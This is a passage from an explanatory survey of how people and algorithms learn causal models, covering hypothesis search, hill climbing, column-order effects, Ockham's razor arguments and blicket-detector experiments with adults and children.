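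A learner who keeps all four probabilities expects A alone to light the machine with a probability of 55%, the sum of the probabilities of hypotheses A and A-or-B. But a learner who must name one hypothesis will name either A or B, and by its own estimate will have a 64% chance of being wrong.

If the truth is A-and-B, the Bayesian learner follows much the same path as the learner that tries single causes first. After a test of A alone stays dark, only B and A-and-B are left, with weights of 4 and 1, so it is 80% sure of B. A valid test has more than doubled the learner's confidence in a false hypothesis. After a test of B alone also stays dark, only A-and-B remains.

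Now suppose the machine gives the wrong response one time in ten. Placing A and B on it together again leaves the odds between A and A-and-B unchanged, because the machine should light nine times in ten under either hypothesis. Each time the machine stays dark with A alone on it, the odds in favor of A fall by a factor of nine. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 for A, one such result is enough to make A-and-B more probable. If they are 1,000 to 1, it takes four. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the results, just as an enumerator never reaches a hypothesis that is missing from its list.

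Many priors put simpler hypotheses first. Gelpi, Prystawski and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Hypothesis Revision in Causal Reasoning Across Development*, used a prior that gives longer causal rules a lower probability, though whether simpler rules should have this advantage is a separate question. In the survey of walking and sleep, no amount of data will correct a misleading prior. Someone who starts out thinking that walking is three times as likely to affect sleep as the reverse will still think so after a million replies.

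### Starting from the present model

A learner can easily rank every hypothesis for three objects, but not for larger systems, since five variables already allow 29,281 arrangements of arrows. Choosing the next test is harder still, because the learner can switch each variable on, switch it off or leave it alone. An ideal learner would have to weigh about 30 million combinations of model, test and outcome to find the most informative test for five variables.

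Bramley and colleagues propose that people instead keep a single causal model and repair it piece by piece. They named their account after the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing only one beam at a time while the rest supports them.

In the Neurath's ship model, the learner adds each new result to a small stock of recent evidence. It then picks two variables and reconsiders the link between them, which can be an arrow in either direction or no arrow, while leaving the rest of its causal model unchanged. The better an option explains the recent evidence, the more likely the learner is to choose it. The learner stops after a few such steps. If its causal model has changed, it discards the stored evidence and starts collecting again, so older results affect later choices only through the current causal model.

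A numerical setting controls how strongly the learner favors the more probable options. Suppose the recent evidence gives the three options for a link probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a setting of 1, the learner chooses them at those rates. Other settings raise each probability to the power of the setting and rescale the results to add up to 100%. At 4, the median in one of the experiments, the rates become about 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. With a very high setting, the learner always takes the most probable option, which computer scientists call hill climbing.

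This kind of search tries the hypotheses closest to the present model first. Suppose a learner sees the machine light with A and B together, adopts "only A", and then forgets that result. The machine next stays dark with C alone and with A alone, so the learner rejects "only A". Suppose also that a single edit can add or remove one active object and choose between AND and OR. Adding an object under an AND rule gives A-and-B or A-and-C, and both fit the two results the learner still remembers. But A-and-C contradicts the forgotten result, since the machine lit without C. "Only B" fits all three results but is two edits away. The enumerator that tries single causes first would have reached "only B" before either pair.

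Hill climbing can also stop at a local optimum, a model that is better than all its neighbors but worse than some more distant one. In an experiment by Gelpi and colleagues, adults performed better when a series of small edits, each an improvement on the last, led from the obvious first guess to the true rule.

### Testing the account on people

Bramley and colleagues compared their model with the behavior of 370 people in three experiments. Participants saw a few circles on a screen. They could fix any circle on or off, leave the others free, and watch what happened. After each test, they drew the arrows they thought connected the circles.

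The first experiment used data from an earlier study of 139 people, who had 12 tests for each of five systems with three variables. In the second, 120 people faced ten systems with three or four variables and had only six or eight tests for each. Their previous drawing disappeared each time, so they couldn't keep an old arrow by doing nothing. The researchers paid them based on how accurate their drawings were at randomly chosen moments, to encourage them to draw their best guess throughout. The third experiment involved 111 students, who weren't told how reliable the connections were.

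People did better than chance but worse than an ideal Bayesian learner with the same evidence. They also changed less from one drawing to the next than simulated learners who picked each drawing afresh from all the models, in proportion to the models' probabilities. In the systems with four variables, people changed an average of 1.7 of the six possible links each time, while the simulated learners changed 2.9. The more successful participants made smaller changes, so the persistence wasn't just carelessness.

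The researchers then fitted several accounts to each person's sequence of drawings. They compared the accounts using BIC, a score that penalizes extra adjustable settings and is lower for better accounts.

| Account | What the learner does after a test | Total BIC | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurath's ship | edits a few links to suit recent evidence | 93,381 | 85 |
| Simple endorsement | draws arrows from circles it switched on to any that then came on, and removes arrows to those that did not | 94,326 | 80 |
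| Win-stay, lose-sample | keeps its model unless the result is surprising, then draws a new one using all the evidence | 97,643 | 102 |
| Random edits | changes a few links regardless of the evidence | 101,837 | 70 |
| Chance | draws any model at random | 149,313 | 4 |

The ideal Bayesian account was well behind the first three and gave the best fit for fewer than 30 people. Neurath's ship had the best total, but simple endorsement beat it in the third experiment, and win-stay, lose-sample fitted more individuals. When Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed Neurath's ship exactly, their analysis misclassified most of those from the first and third experiments, usually as random edits. Some of the 70 people in that row may therefore have been using the evidence.

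In all three leading accounts, the learner holds one model at a time, so the experiments support that idea more firmly than they support the ideas that learners make small edits to the model or forget evidence. People's predictions also support the one-model idea. In the third experiment, participants predicted the result of each test before seeing it, and their predictions matched their latest drawing better than they matched an average over all possible models, although the effects were small.

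The order in which learners consider possible causal links can affect which model they adopt, as the most common mistake in the third experiment shows. Suppose x affects y and y affects z, but x has no direct effect on z. Switching x on tends to bring on both y and z, so to find out whether x also affects z directly, a learner has to switch x on while holding y off. A learner who has already drawn the arrows from x to y and from y to z can see why this is necessary, but one who considers x and z first has no reason to hold y off and will probably draw an arrow straight from x to z. Seventeen of the 111 students drew this extra arrow.

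### The order of columns in a data file

Programs that learn causal models from data often use hill climbing too. A typical one starts with no arrows and scores each model on how well it fits the data, usually with a penalty for complexity. At each step, it tries every way of adding, deleting or reversing one arrow and makes the change that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score.

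Common scoring rules give Markov equivalent models the same score. This seems fair, since independences in the data don't distinguish such models, but it means that the first arrow always scores the same in both directions. The hill-climbing algorithm in bnlearn, a widely used software package, chooses the direction based on the order of the columns.

This can go wrong in the example of two coins and a bell, where the correct model has an arrow from each coin to the bell. Suppose the data cover many tosses and the program breaks ties by pointing the arrow from the earlier column to the later one.

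If the coins come first in the file, the program begins with an arrow from one coin to the bell. It then adds an arrow from the other coin to the bell, which scores better than the reverse arrow because the two coins together determine the bell exactly. The program stops there with the correct model.

If the bell comes first, the program begins with an arrow from the bell to one coin. An arrow from the bell to the other coin now ties with its reverse, and the column order again breaks the tie in favor of the wrong direction. This model implies that the coins are independent once we know whether the bell rang, which is false, so the program adds an arrow between the coins. Now every pair is connected. Deleting any arrow would make the fit worse, and reversing one would leave the score unchanged at best, so the program stops. The resulting model fits the data as well as the correct one, but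 it predicts that ringing the bell by hand would affect how the coins land.

The correct model has a better score because it is simpler, but the program would have to make two reversals that don't improve the score before deleting the arrow between the coins would improve it. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) mentions a variant of hill climbing that makes such reversals at random. The variant's inventors reported considerably higher accuracy.

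Kitson and Constantinou measured the effect of column order using 16 known networks with between 8 and 109 variables. They generated artificial data from each network and arranged the columns alphabetically, with causes before effects, and with effects before causes. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses true links, adds false ones or gets a link's direction wrong. Because they compared groups of equivalent models, a program was not penalized for its choice of direction where independences could not determine it.

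| Change, with hill climbing and 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows of data | Mean gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| From the worst column order to the best | 0.412 |
| From alphabetical order to the best | 0.215 |
| A hundred times as much data | 0.161 |
| A different scoring rule (BDeu instead of BIC) | 0.028 |

The figure of 0.412 comes from comparing two extremes. Alphabetical order is closer to what happens in practice, since variable names usually have little to do with causes. Still, switching from alphabetical order to the best order improved accuracy more than using 100 times as much data did. But nobody can simply choose the best order, because putting causes before effects requires knowing which variables are the causes.

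The effect of column order varied between networks. In the 56-variable Hailfinder network, the first eight arrows that the program added to a sample of 10,000 rows each joined a separate pair of variables, so the column order decided the direction of all eight. With large samples, the gap between the best and worst orders in this network was more than 0.5. The gap was much smaller in networks where the program made fewer arbitrary choices. With small samples, the amount of data mattered more than the order. Increasing the sample from 10 to 1,000 rows raised F1 by 0.360, while changing from the worst order to the best raised it by 0.166.

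The order had much less effect on how well the finished models fitted the data than on whether their arrows were right, so someone who checked only the fit could easily miss the problem.

Other algorithms were less sensitive to column order, but all were affected. Going from the worst order to the best raised F1 by 0.278 for Tabu, a version of hill climbing that can temporarily accept a lower score, and by about 0.26 for two hybrid methods that first use independence tests to narrow down the possible links. For three methods based entirely on independence tests, the gains were between 0.021 and 0.104. One of these was PC-Stable, which was designed not to depend on column order.

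The column order also changed which algorithm performed best. Hill climbing was the most accurate of the seven with the best order, but PC-Stable beat it by 0.158 with the worst order. A researcher who compares algorithms using a single order may therefore be partly measuring how well each one suits that order.

*Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2025) presents versions of hill climbing and Tabu that first work out their own order for the variables, so rearranging the columns of the data no longer changes the result. Researchers with the same data will then get the same model, but that model may be wrong if the order puts effects before causes.

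## Does preferring simple causal models prevent the failure?

Preferring simple causal models does not prevent the failure. It can reduce how often a learner switches hypotheses and how much data it needs to choose well from a given set of them. But neither benefit makes the simplest model that fits the data more likely to be true or to hold in a new setting.

Scientists most often recommend trying the simplest explanations first, a principle known as Ockham's razor, but other orders can also work in the long run. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, studied learners who make successive yes-or-no predictions about a fixed but unknown rule. Lu proved that whenever some learner can make only finitely many mistakes, a learner can do so by relying on a single fixed ranking of finite sets of observations. That ranking need not be based on simplicity.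 The learner's final predictions are guaranteed to be right only for the cases that actually come up, and may be wrong for all the others.

### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly and his colleagues argue that starting simple is the most direct route to the truth, even when the truth is complex. In their Ockham efficiency theorem, they count retractions, the times a learner gives up a conclusion. The theorem applies to effects that may take arbitrarily long to appear but that the learner never forgets once they do. In a causal network, such an effect is a newly discovered dependence that forces the learner to add an arrow, so simpler models have fewer arrows.

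Suppose two engineers want to know which of two additives, P and Q, affect how long a battery lasts. Three of the possible models form a nested chain: no arrows, an arrow from P, and arrows from both P and Q. Either effect may be so weak that it takes years of testing to detect. One engineer starts with no arrows and adds each one when its effect appears, while the other starts with both arrows.

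| Time | Effects detected so far | Engineer who starts with no arrows | Engineer who starts with both arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | none | no arrows | P and Q |
| Year 10 | none | no arrows | no arrows (1st retraction) |
| Year 20 | P | P (1st retraction) | P (2nd retraction) |
| Year 30 | P and Q | P and Q (2nd retraction) | P and Q (3rd retraction) |

If no effects appear, the second engineer has to drop her arrows eventually. Otherwise she would never reach the truth if neither additive did anything. But the effects can still appear after that, and then she has to put the arrows back one at a time. In general, a learner who jumps ahead to a model n steps up the chain can make n + 1 retractions, while one who climbs the chain in order makes n.

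Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* compares methods that eventually reach the truth and never choose a theory that the evidence has refuted. Under some conditions on the question, the efficient methods are exactly those that choose a theory only when it is the single simplest one left, and keep it as long as it remains the single simplest. Choosing theories at random does not improve on this. The proof covers effects that are unmistakable once they appear. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe an extension to truly statistical theories, including causal networks, as a larger ambition. Their paper on causal flipping, which showed that some reversals are unavoidable, applies the same reasoning to causal discovery from samples.

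The theorem compares worst cases, so a learner who starts with a complex model can still do better by luck. If both additives show their effects in the first year, the second engineer never has to change her mind, but the first does.

The theorem also gives no reason to choose between equally simple models. After the first two tests of the machine with three objects, four hypotheses remained. "Only A" and "only B" have one arrow each, and A-or-B and A-and-B have two each. A learner who applies the theorem by counting arrows should therefore suspend judgment between A and B rather than adopt whichever comes first. In the survey of walking and sleep, the learner would have to suspend judgment forever. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that Kelly's argument cannot justify a choice between theories that even unlimited data would not rule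 out, because no method is then guaranteed to reach the truth.

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the efficiency argument doesn't justify acting on a theory's predictions. Accepted aerodynamics has a rival that fits every flight so far but predicts that planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Passengers need a reason to trust the accepted theory's prediction about tomorrow's flight, but the efficiency argument only gives them a reason to expect fewer changes of mind on the way to the truth, however long that takes. Kelly could reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency may be the most we can hope for. Fitzpatrick answers that a justification of scientific method must still support some confidence in what our best theories predict.

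Fitzpatrick's objection is hard to answer for new settings. In year 10, both engineers think neither additive matters. If one of them leaves Q out of a battery meant for a cold climate, the theorem gives her no reason to believe that this is safe. Kelly himself allows, in *A close shave with realism*, that preferring the simplest theory may point the wrong way in the short run.

### Less data for a simpler set of hypotheses

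Another defense of simplicity is that simpler theories predict better. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that this defense does not cover predictions about interventions. An equation might accurately predict cancer rates from the number of ashtrays but be badly wrong about how those rates would change if a government banned ashtrays.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives a careful version of the argument from prediction. A learner draws examples at random from a fixed but unknown source. It then picks, from a set of rules called a hypothesis class, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples. The error rate of this rule on further cases has two parts:

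error of the chosen rule = error of the best rule in the class + extra error from not having picked the best rule.

A simpler class of rules gives a better guarantee about the extra error. Sterkenburg measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class has a rule to match every possible pattern of answers.

Suppose a baker wants to predict from the temperature of the room whether dough will double in size within two hours. One class contains all the rules of the form "yes, if the room is warmer than t degrees". For any single temperature, some of these rules give yes and others no. But for two temperatures, none gives yes for the cooler one and no for the warmer one, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of rules "yes, if the room is between s and t degrees" can produce every pattern of answers for two temperatures but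 not yes, no, yes for three, so its VC dimension is 2.

If d is the VC dimension, the number of examples needed to keep the extra error below ε, except with probability δ, is proportional to

(d − log δ) / ε²

within constant factors. With δ at 5%, −log δ is about 3. Going from d = 1 to d = 100 therefore multiplies this expression by about 26, and halving ε multiplies it by 4.

The guarantee depends on how simple the class of rules is, whether or not the rules in it are simple. A class containing a single bizarre rule has a VC dimension of zero, because the learner has only one rule to choose from. The extra error is then also zero, but the rule may be useless. For any class, there are situations in which even its best rule does badly. Sterkenburg therefore advises learners to express what they already know as a class of rules, and to make that class as simple as their knowledge allows. He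 does not assume that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, read him the same way and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also question why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could report what each plausible one predicts.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. If the baker's records come from kitchens between 5 and 35 °C, some rule of the form "warmer than t" will probably do very well in other such kitchens. But the same rule predicts that dough will double at 70 °C, a temperature that kills yeast. The more complex class contains the right rule, but it would not have helped the baker, because the kitchen records fit every upper limit above 35 °C equally well. Sterkenburg accepts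 that actions can change the source of the data, and treats this as a limit on the scope of statistical learning theory.

### Simple in which language?

Both arguments assume that we can tell which models are simpler. Goodman's original version of the emerald puzzle shows why this is hard. An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. It is bleen if the colors are swapped. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well.

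In English, "all emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because it involves no change in 2050. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would describe green emeralds as grue if first observed before 2050 and bleen if first observed later. In that language, "all emeralds are green" is the claim that involves a change.

Counting arrows has the same problem. How fast a bathtub fills depends on both the hot tap and the cold tap, so a model with the two taps as variables needs two arrows. Many bathrooms instead have one control for total flow and another for temperature. With those as the variables, the filling speed needs only one arrow, even though the water behaves the same way under both descriptions.

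Kelly replies that a theory's complexity should depend on the question being asked, not on the words used to state it. Fitzpatrick explains that the relevant order is the one in which an efficient method would adopt the theories. Suppose emeralds are either all green or green up to some date and blue from then on. A learner who starts with "all green" needs at most one retraction. One who starts with a change in 2050 may need two, because if emeralds are still green in 2050, the learner may switch to "all green" and then have to switch again if blue ones turn up later. The number of retractions is the same in either language.

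The reply works for a fixed list of hypotheses, but the result depends heavily on which list the learner chooses. Suppose the learner had instead considered "all grue" and hypotheses in which emeralds are grue up to some date and bleen from then on. "All green" is also on this list, as the hypothesis in which the change comes in 2050. A learner who starts with "all grue" needs at most one retraction, while one who starts with "all green" may need two. Simplicity now depends on the hypothesis space instead of the language, and the learner has to choose that space before the efficiency argument can start.

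### How far a change of language can go

Some researchers measure simplicity by the length of a hypothesis's shortest description in a programming language. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes 5 bits is one eighth as probable as one that takes 2.

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, shows how much a preference for simple models depends on the language used to describe them. If "only A" takes 2 bits and "A-and-B" takes 5, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of "only A". In another language that swaps the two descriptions, the odds are 8 to 1 against it. Muhlstein proved that a suitable language can produce any ranking of any finite set of hypotheses. A finite amount of data may rule out some hypotheses, but a change of language can still put the rest in any order.

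When the data are noisy, the choice of language can even lead a learner to keep favoring a hypothesis that the evidence counts against. Suppose again that the machine gives the wrong response one time in ten. If it stays dark ten times in a row with A alone on it, the evidence favors A-and-B over A by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But in a language that needs 32 more bits for A-and-B than for A, the prior odds favor A by about 4.3 billion to 1, so the learner will still think A slightly more probable.

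The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through a translator. Putting the translator in front of each program adds a fixed number of bits, so the lengths of a hypothesis's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for all hypotheses. Changing the language can therefore shift the odds between hypotheses only by a limited factor, which enough informative data will outweigh. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue on this basis that the choice of language matters only for short sequences of observations.

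However, "short" can still mean hundreds of observations. Each dark result with A alone provides about 3.2 bits of evidence, since 2^3.2 is about 9. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, which is small for a program, the learner may need more than 300 such results to make up the difference. Many causal judgments rest on only a handful. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any continuation of a short sequence, some language will favor it. The constant also depends on which two languages are compared, and it can be much larger for other pairs. We can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest language either. Muhlstein points out that whichever language we start from will seem the simplest, because all the others need a translator.

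Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving the learner a lot of relevant background knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the new observations. The whole sequence is then long, so the choice of language matters much less. This is sensible, but the choice between models then depends mostly on the background knowledge, when it was supposed to depend on simplicity.

More data of the same kind may not help in a new setting either. Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit on a learner's future errors. The limit depends on how much more information the learner needs, given its observations so far, to describe the process that produces the data. The learner may need very little if the future resembles the past, but if the future is very different, the limit is almost as high as before the learner saw anything.

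### Learning which rules to expect

Muhlstein concludes that our sense of what is simple comes from earlier learning, which each learner passes on to the next. If so, a learner's inductive bias can come from experience, and psychologists have worked out how this might happen.

In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use "overhypothesis" to mean a general belief about what kind of rule holds in a domain. For example, a child who has noticed that things with the same name tend to have the same shape can guess from one example what else a new word applies to. They argue that learning is impossible without overhypotheses, and that some must be innate but learners can acquire the others from data.

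Griffiths and Tenenbaum distinguish three kinds of general knowledge used in causal learning: what kinds of things there are, which causal relations between them are plausible, and what form those relations take. Young children, for instance, think a lamp is more likely than a fan to produce a spot of light, which is knowledge about plausibility. The belief that machines of a certain type need all their active objects at once is knowledge about form.

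A hierarchical Bayesian model represents such learning with hypotheses about a particular machine on a lower level and hypotheses about machines in general on an upper level. Each machine the learner works out provides evidence about the upper level, which sets the prior probabilities for the next machine.

Suppose a factory makes machines of three kinds. Some have one active object, some have two and need either of them (OR), and some have two and need both (AND). The learner doesn't know how common each kind is and considers all proportions equally likely at first. After n machines, k of them of a given kind, the probability that the next machine is of that kind is

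(k + 1) / (n + 3).

A novice who has seen no machines gives each kind a probability of 1/3. An experienced learner who has worked out six machines, all of them AND machines, gives AND a probability of 7/9 and the other two kinds 1/9 each. Both learners now get a new machine with objects A, B and C, and within each kind they treat every choice of active objects as equally likely. As before, the machine lights with A and B together and stays dark with C alone. They then try A alone, and the machine stays dark.

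| Hypothesis | Novice, before trying A alone | Experienced learner, before trying A alone | Novice, after A alone stays dark | Experienced learner, after A alone stays dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Only B | 25% | 10% | 50% | 12.5% |
| A-or-B | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A-and-B | 25% | 70% | 50% | 87.5% |

The same three results leave the novice undecided but make the experienced learner fairly confident of A-and-B. In the previous section, a Bayesian learner that prefers single causes was 80% sure of "only B" after seeing these results. In a factory that mostly makes AND machines, the learned bias is a better guide than the preference for simplicity.

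Adults can learn from experience whether causes in a domain combine by AND or by OR. *Learning the form of causal relationships* (Lucas and Griffiths, 2010) tested a hierarchical model of this learning in five experimental studies, including how experience in one domain affects learning in another. *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) describes a similar model that learns what the causal models of several objects have in common and uses this to learn about new objects faster. However, practice does not guarantee that a learner draws the right general lesson. Transformers trained on planetary orbits are an example of this in AI systems.

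### When the domain changes

Now suppose the new machine comes from a different factory, where most machines have one active object, and only B lights this one. The experienced learner doesn't know this. After A alone fails to light the machine, the learner is still 87.5% sure that it needs both A and B. B alone would light the machine, but the learner expects it not to and may be too confident to try it.

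If the learner does try B alone, that one result identifies the right rule for the machine. The learner's general belief about machines takes longer to change. After six AND machines and one machine with a single active object, it still gives AND a probability of 70% for the next machine, and a single cause only 20%. The more evidence the learner saw for the bias in the old domain, the longer the bias misleads it in the new one. After six AND machines, it takes six single-cause machines before the learner considers the two kinds equally likely, and after 60 it would take 60.

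A third level can reduce this problem. The learner could keep separate estimates for each factory and use its experience of several factories to judge how much they tend to differ. If they differ a lot, it should start almost from scratch with machines from a new factory. But this only works if the learner can tell that a machine comes from a new factory. If the machine looks the same as those from the old factory and carries no label, the learner will count it as one more of them.

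Learners can also look for evidence about the general rule. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, propose a hierarchical model in which people seek information about overhypotheses as well as about the causal relationship in front of them. Such a learner has an extra reason to try B alone, even if it is fairly sure how this machine works, because the result could show that machines here do not follow the pattern it has learned to expect.

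## Do people hold on to the first causal model that fits?

Many people hold on to the first causal model that fits, and some keep it even after seeing evidence against it. Adults expect certain kinds of causal rule, tend to adjust a first guess instead of replacing it, and build later ideas out of earlier ones. Their choices can also prevent them from seeing evidence that would correct their model. But these effects vary in strength, and keeping a model that works is often sensible.

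### Adults expect one cause to be enough

Adults find it hard to learn that a machine needs two objects at once, even after seeing another machine that does. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) compared university students with children who were mostly four or five years old. Their machine lit up for certain objects, which they called "blickets". In their second experiment, some participants first watched an OR machine, while others watched an AND machine, which lit only for a particular pair.

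Everyone then saw the same results with three new objects, D, E and F. The machine stayed dark three times with D alone and once with E alone. It lit twice with D and F together, and once with all three. If one blicket is enough, only F can be a blicket. If the machine needs two, D and F must both be blickets, and E may be one as well. Nobody saw F tested alone, which would have distinguished the two models.

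After the AND demonstrations, 92% of the 25 children called D a blicket, but only 25% of the 28 adults did. When asked which objects they would use to turn the machine on, 21 children chose more than one, while 18 adults chose just one. Adults most often chose F alone, which would not turn on a machine like the one they had just watched.

This second question matters because children might be more willing than adults to call things blickets. The children didn't say yes to everything, either. After the OR demonstrations, only 32% called D a blicket, and none chose more than one object. Among children who saw no demonstrations, 42% called D a blicket. So children seem to lean towards OR rules too, but a few demonstrations are enough to change their minds.

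Adults showed the same preference in a third experiment without a machine, in which colored flowers made a toy bear sneeze. After AND demonstrations, 25 of 27 adults blamed flower F and none blamed flower D.

Lucas and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the answers. In this model, the probability that the machine lights with n blickets on it is

1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

where g measures how reliable the machine is and b is roughly the number of blickets it needs. If g is 5 and b is 0.2, one blicket lights the machine 98% of the time. If b is 1.2, one blicket lights it 27% of the time and two light it 98% of the time. The adults' answers matched those of a learner who starts out almost certain that b is close to 0.2. The children's answers matched those of a learner who expects a value around 1.2 but thinks a wide range is possible.

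The researchers acknowledge that the results also fit another explanation. Children may have much the same expectations as adults but search more widely, trying hypotheses that adults would pass over.

Adults who believe that one blicket is enough might also explain away the evidence by supposing that the machine sometimes fails to respond. Rett, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019), in *I Never Even Considered That!*, tested this by varying what adults knew about the role of chance in one experiment and the physical design of the machine in another. They concluded that dismissing evidence as noise may not fully explain why adults miss AND rules, and that adults often fail to think of such a rule at all. If so, more evidence alone may not correct the mistake, because it can't make learners more confident in a hypothesis they have never considered.

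The gap between children and adults may not be the same everywhere. Wente et al. (2017) noted that the earlier studies had all tested children from similar, fairly well-off backgrounds.

### Repairing the first guess instead of replacing it

A plausible first guess can make the true cause harder to find. Herbst, Lucas and Buchsbaum (2017), in *Investigating the Explore/Exploit Trade-off in Adult Causal Inferences*, imagine someone who gets a rash after every candy bar they buy from a vending machine. The candy is the obvious explanation, and the person might refine it by suspecting the nuts or the chocolate. But if the coins cause the rash, no refinement of the candy theory will identify them.

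Ninety adults watched 20 patterned blocks go onto a machine one at a time. For the first 15 blocks, the background color seemed to determine whether the machine lit up. The last five broke this rule. All the blocks stayed on the screen, sorted by whether they had lit the machine.

For half the participants, the true rule was a complicated extension of the color rule, in which the background color determined which of two small features mattered. For the other half, the rule was simpler but ignored the background, and a block worked if its two small features had the same color.

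Participants later had to pick the working block from each of four pairs. Those with the complicated rule averaged 2.53 correct choices, and those with the simple rule averaged 2.24. Guessing would average 2. The difference is modest, but it goes against what a preference for simplicity would predict.

It also doesn't seem to come from a preference for the complicated rule. When 51 other adults saw a single block that fitted both rules, 22 thought the complicated rule was more likely and 29 thought the simple one was. When the researchers told the original participants the true rule, those in the simple-rule group tended to prefer it to their own, which suggests they hadn't thought of it before.

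Many people in both groups seem to have kept the color rule, even though the five blocks that had already contradicted it were still on the screen. On test blocks that broke the rule, the two groups averaged 0.77 and 0.42 out of 2, below the 1 that guessing would give.

A follow-up by Gelpi and colleagues shows why the simple rule was harder to reach. The color rule was correct for seven of the ten blocks. In the complicated-rule condition, adding one exception to the color rule makes it correct for nine, and further changes make it correct for all ten. In the simple-rule condition, small changes make the color rule worse before they make it better, and one such change leaves it correct for only two. A learner who makes only small repairs that improve the fit, much as in the Neurath's ship model, will therefore get stuck at seven.

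After ten blocks, an ideal Bayesian learner would be almost certain of the simple rule and somewhat less sure of the complicated one. The 90 adults in this study showed the opposite pattern. In the simple-rule condition, the color rule predicted their choices better than the true rule or the ideal learner did.

Ninety children aged four to six did about equally well in both conditions. Thirty of them said the color rule out loud while watching, so they had noticed it too. The children may have been more willing than adults to abandon the rule, but they were less accurate overall, and some came up with rules about the order in which colors or positions appeared. Gelpi and colleagues were still collecting data from children when they reported these results.

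### The same evidence in a different order

Psychologists in Edinburgh ran four experiments with 570 participants to find out how the order of evidence affects what people learn from it. Participants watched "magic eggs" with stripes and spots bump into sticks and change the number of segments in them. The rule in the first experiment was

new length = stripes × old length − spots.

An egg with two stripes and one spot would therefore turn a stick of three segments into one of five. The second experiment swapped the roles of stripes and spots, and the results below combine both experiments.

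One group saw three simple examples, in which only the multiplying feature was present, and then three complex examples with both features. Another group saw the complex examples first. By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples and could scroll back to any of them.

| Result after all six examples | Simple examples first | Complex examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for new eggs and sticks | 44.7% | 22.6% |
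| Participants who stated the full rule | 37.8% | 6% |

Guessing would get about 6% of predictions right. Of the people who worked out from the simple examples that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to state the full rule. Of those who started with the complex examples, 89% first wrote a complicated description or a separate rule for each case. Half of these people kept their complicated account or added to it after seeing the simple examples.

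The researchers explain this with a model of a learner that stores and reuses partial rules. The learner starts with ten building blocks: the number of stripes, the number of spots, the length of the stick, the numbers 0 to 3, and the operations of adding, subtracting and multiplying. It combines these into candidate rules and checks which ones fit. It stores up to three that fit, along with their parts, and can then use each stored piece as a single block.

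Storing part of a rule makes the full rule easier to find. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner picks every block with equal probability. The full rule needs five blocks (stripes, ×, length, −, spots), so the chance of picking the right ones in order is 1 in 100,000. If the learner has already stored "stripes × length" as a single block, it needs only three blocks from a set of eleven, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,331. A learner who starts with the complex examples is unlikely to find a rule that fits them, so it will probably have no useful piece to store.

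A rival model without this kind of storage usually found the full rule regardless of which examples came first, but the participants did not. The version that matched participants best sometimes worked through the examples in reverse, which participants could also do by scrolling back, but it could not express the if-then rules that many of them wrote.

Order also influenced which of two equally good rules people chose. Some participants saw the simple examples and then three in which every egg had exactly one stripe. These six examples fit both "stripes × length − spots" and "stripes × (length − spots)". For an egg with two stripes and one spot and a stick of three segments, the first formula gives a stick of five segments and the second gives four. About 24.5% of participants stated the first formula, and only one person stated the second.

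People may have reused "stripes × length", or they may prefer to subtract last. The researchers tested this by showing other participants the subtraction before the multiplication, which should favor the second formula if people reuse what they learned first. Of these participants, 8.7% stated the first formula, compared with 25.4% of those who saw the usual order, which suggests that reuse influenced their answers. But only five people stated the second formula, so a general preference for subtracting last seems to have influenced them too.

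In *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2021), participants saw one stone change another and then predicted what would happen with new pairs of stones. Their predictions depended partly on which pairs came first. The researchers reproduced this effect with a simulated learner that keeps using its current causal categories until they fail to explain a new case.

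However, early evidence does not always have the most influence. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) reviews experiments in which a cause promotes an effect in the first half and prevents it in the second. In some, people's final judgments leaned towards what they saw first, and in others towards what they saw last, though usually only slightly. Rottman and Zhang also found that people can notice when a cause is getting stronger or weaker.

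The difference may come from the task. People in these experiments already know which cause to consider and only have to judge its strength, so they can average over what they have seen. In the magic egg task, they have to come up with the rule themselves, and a bad start leaves them with nothing to build on.

### When a belief hides the evidence against it

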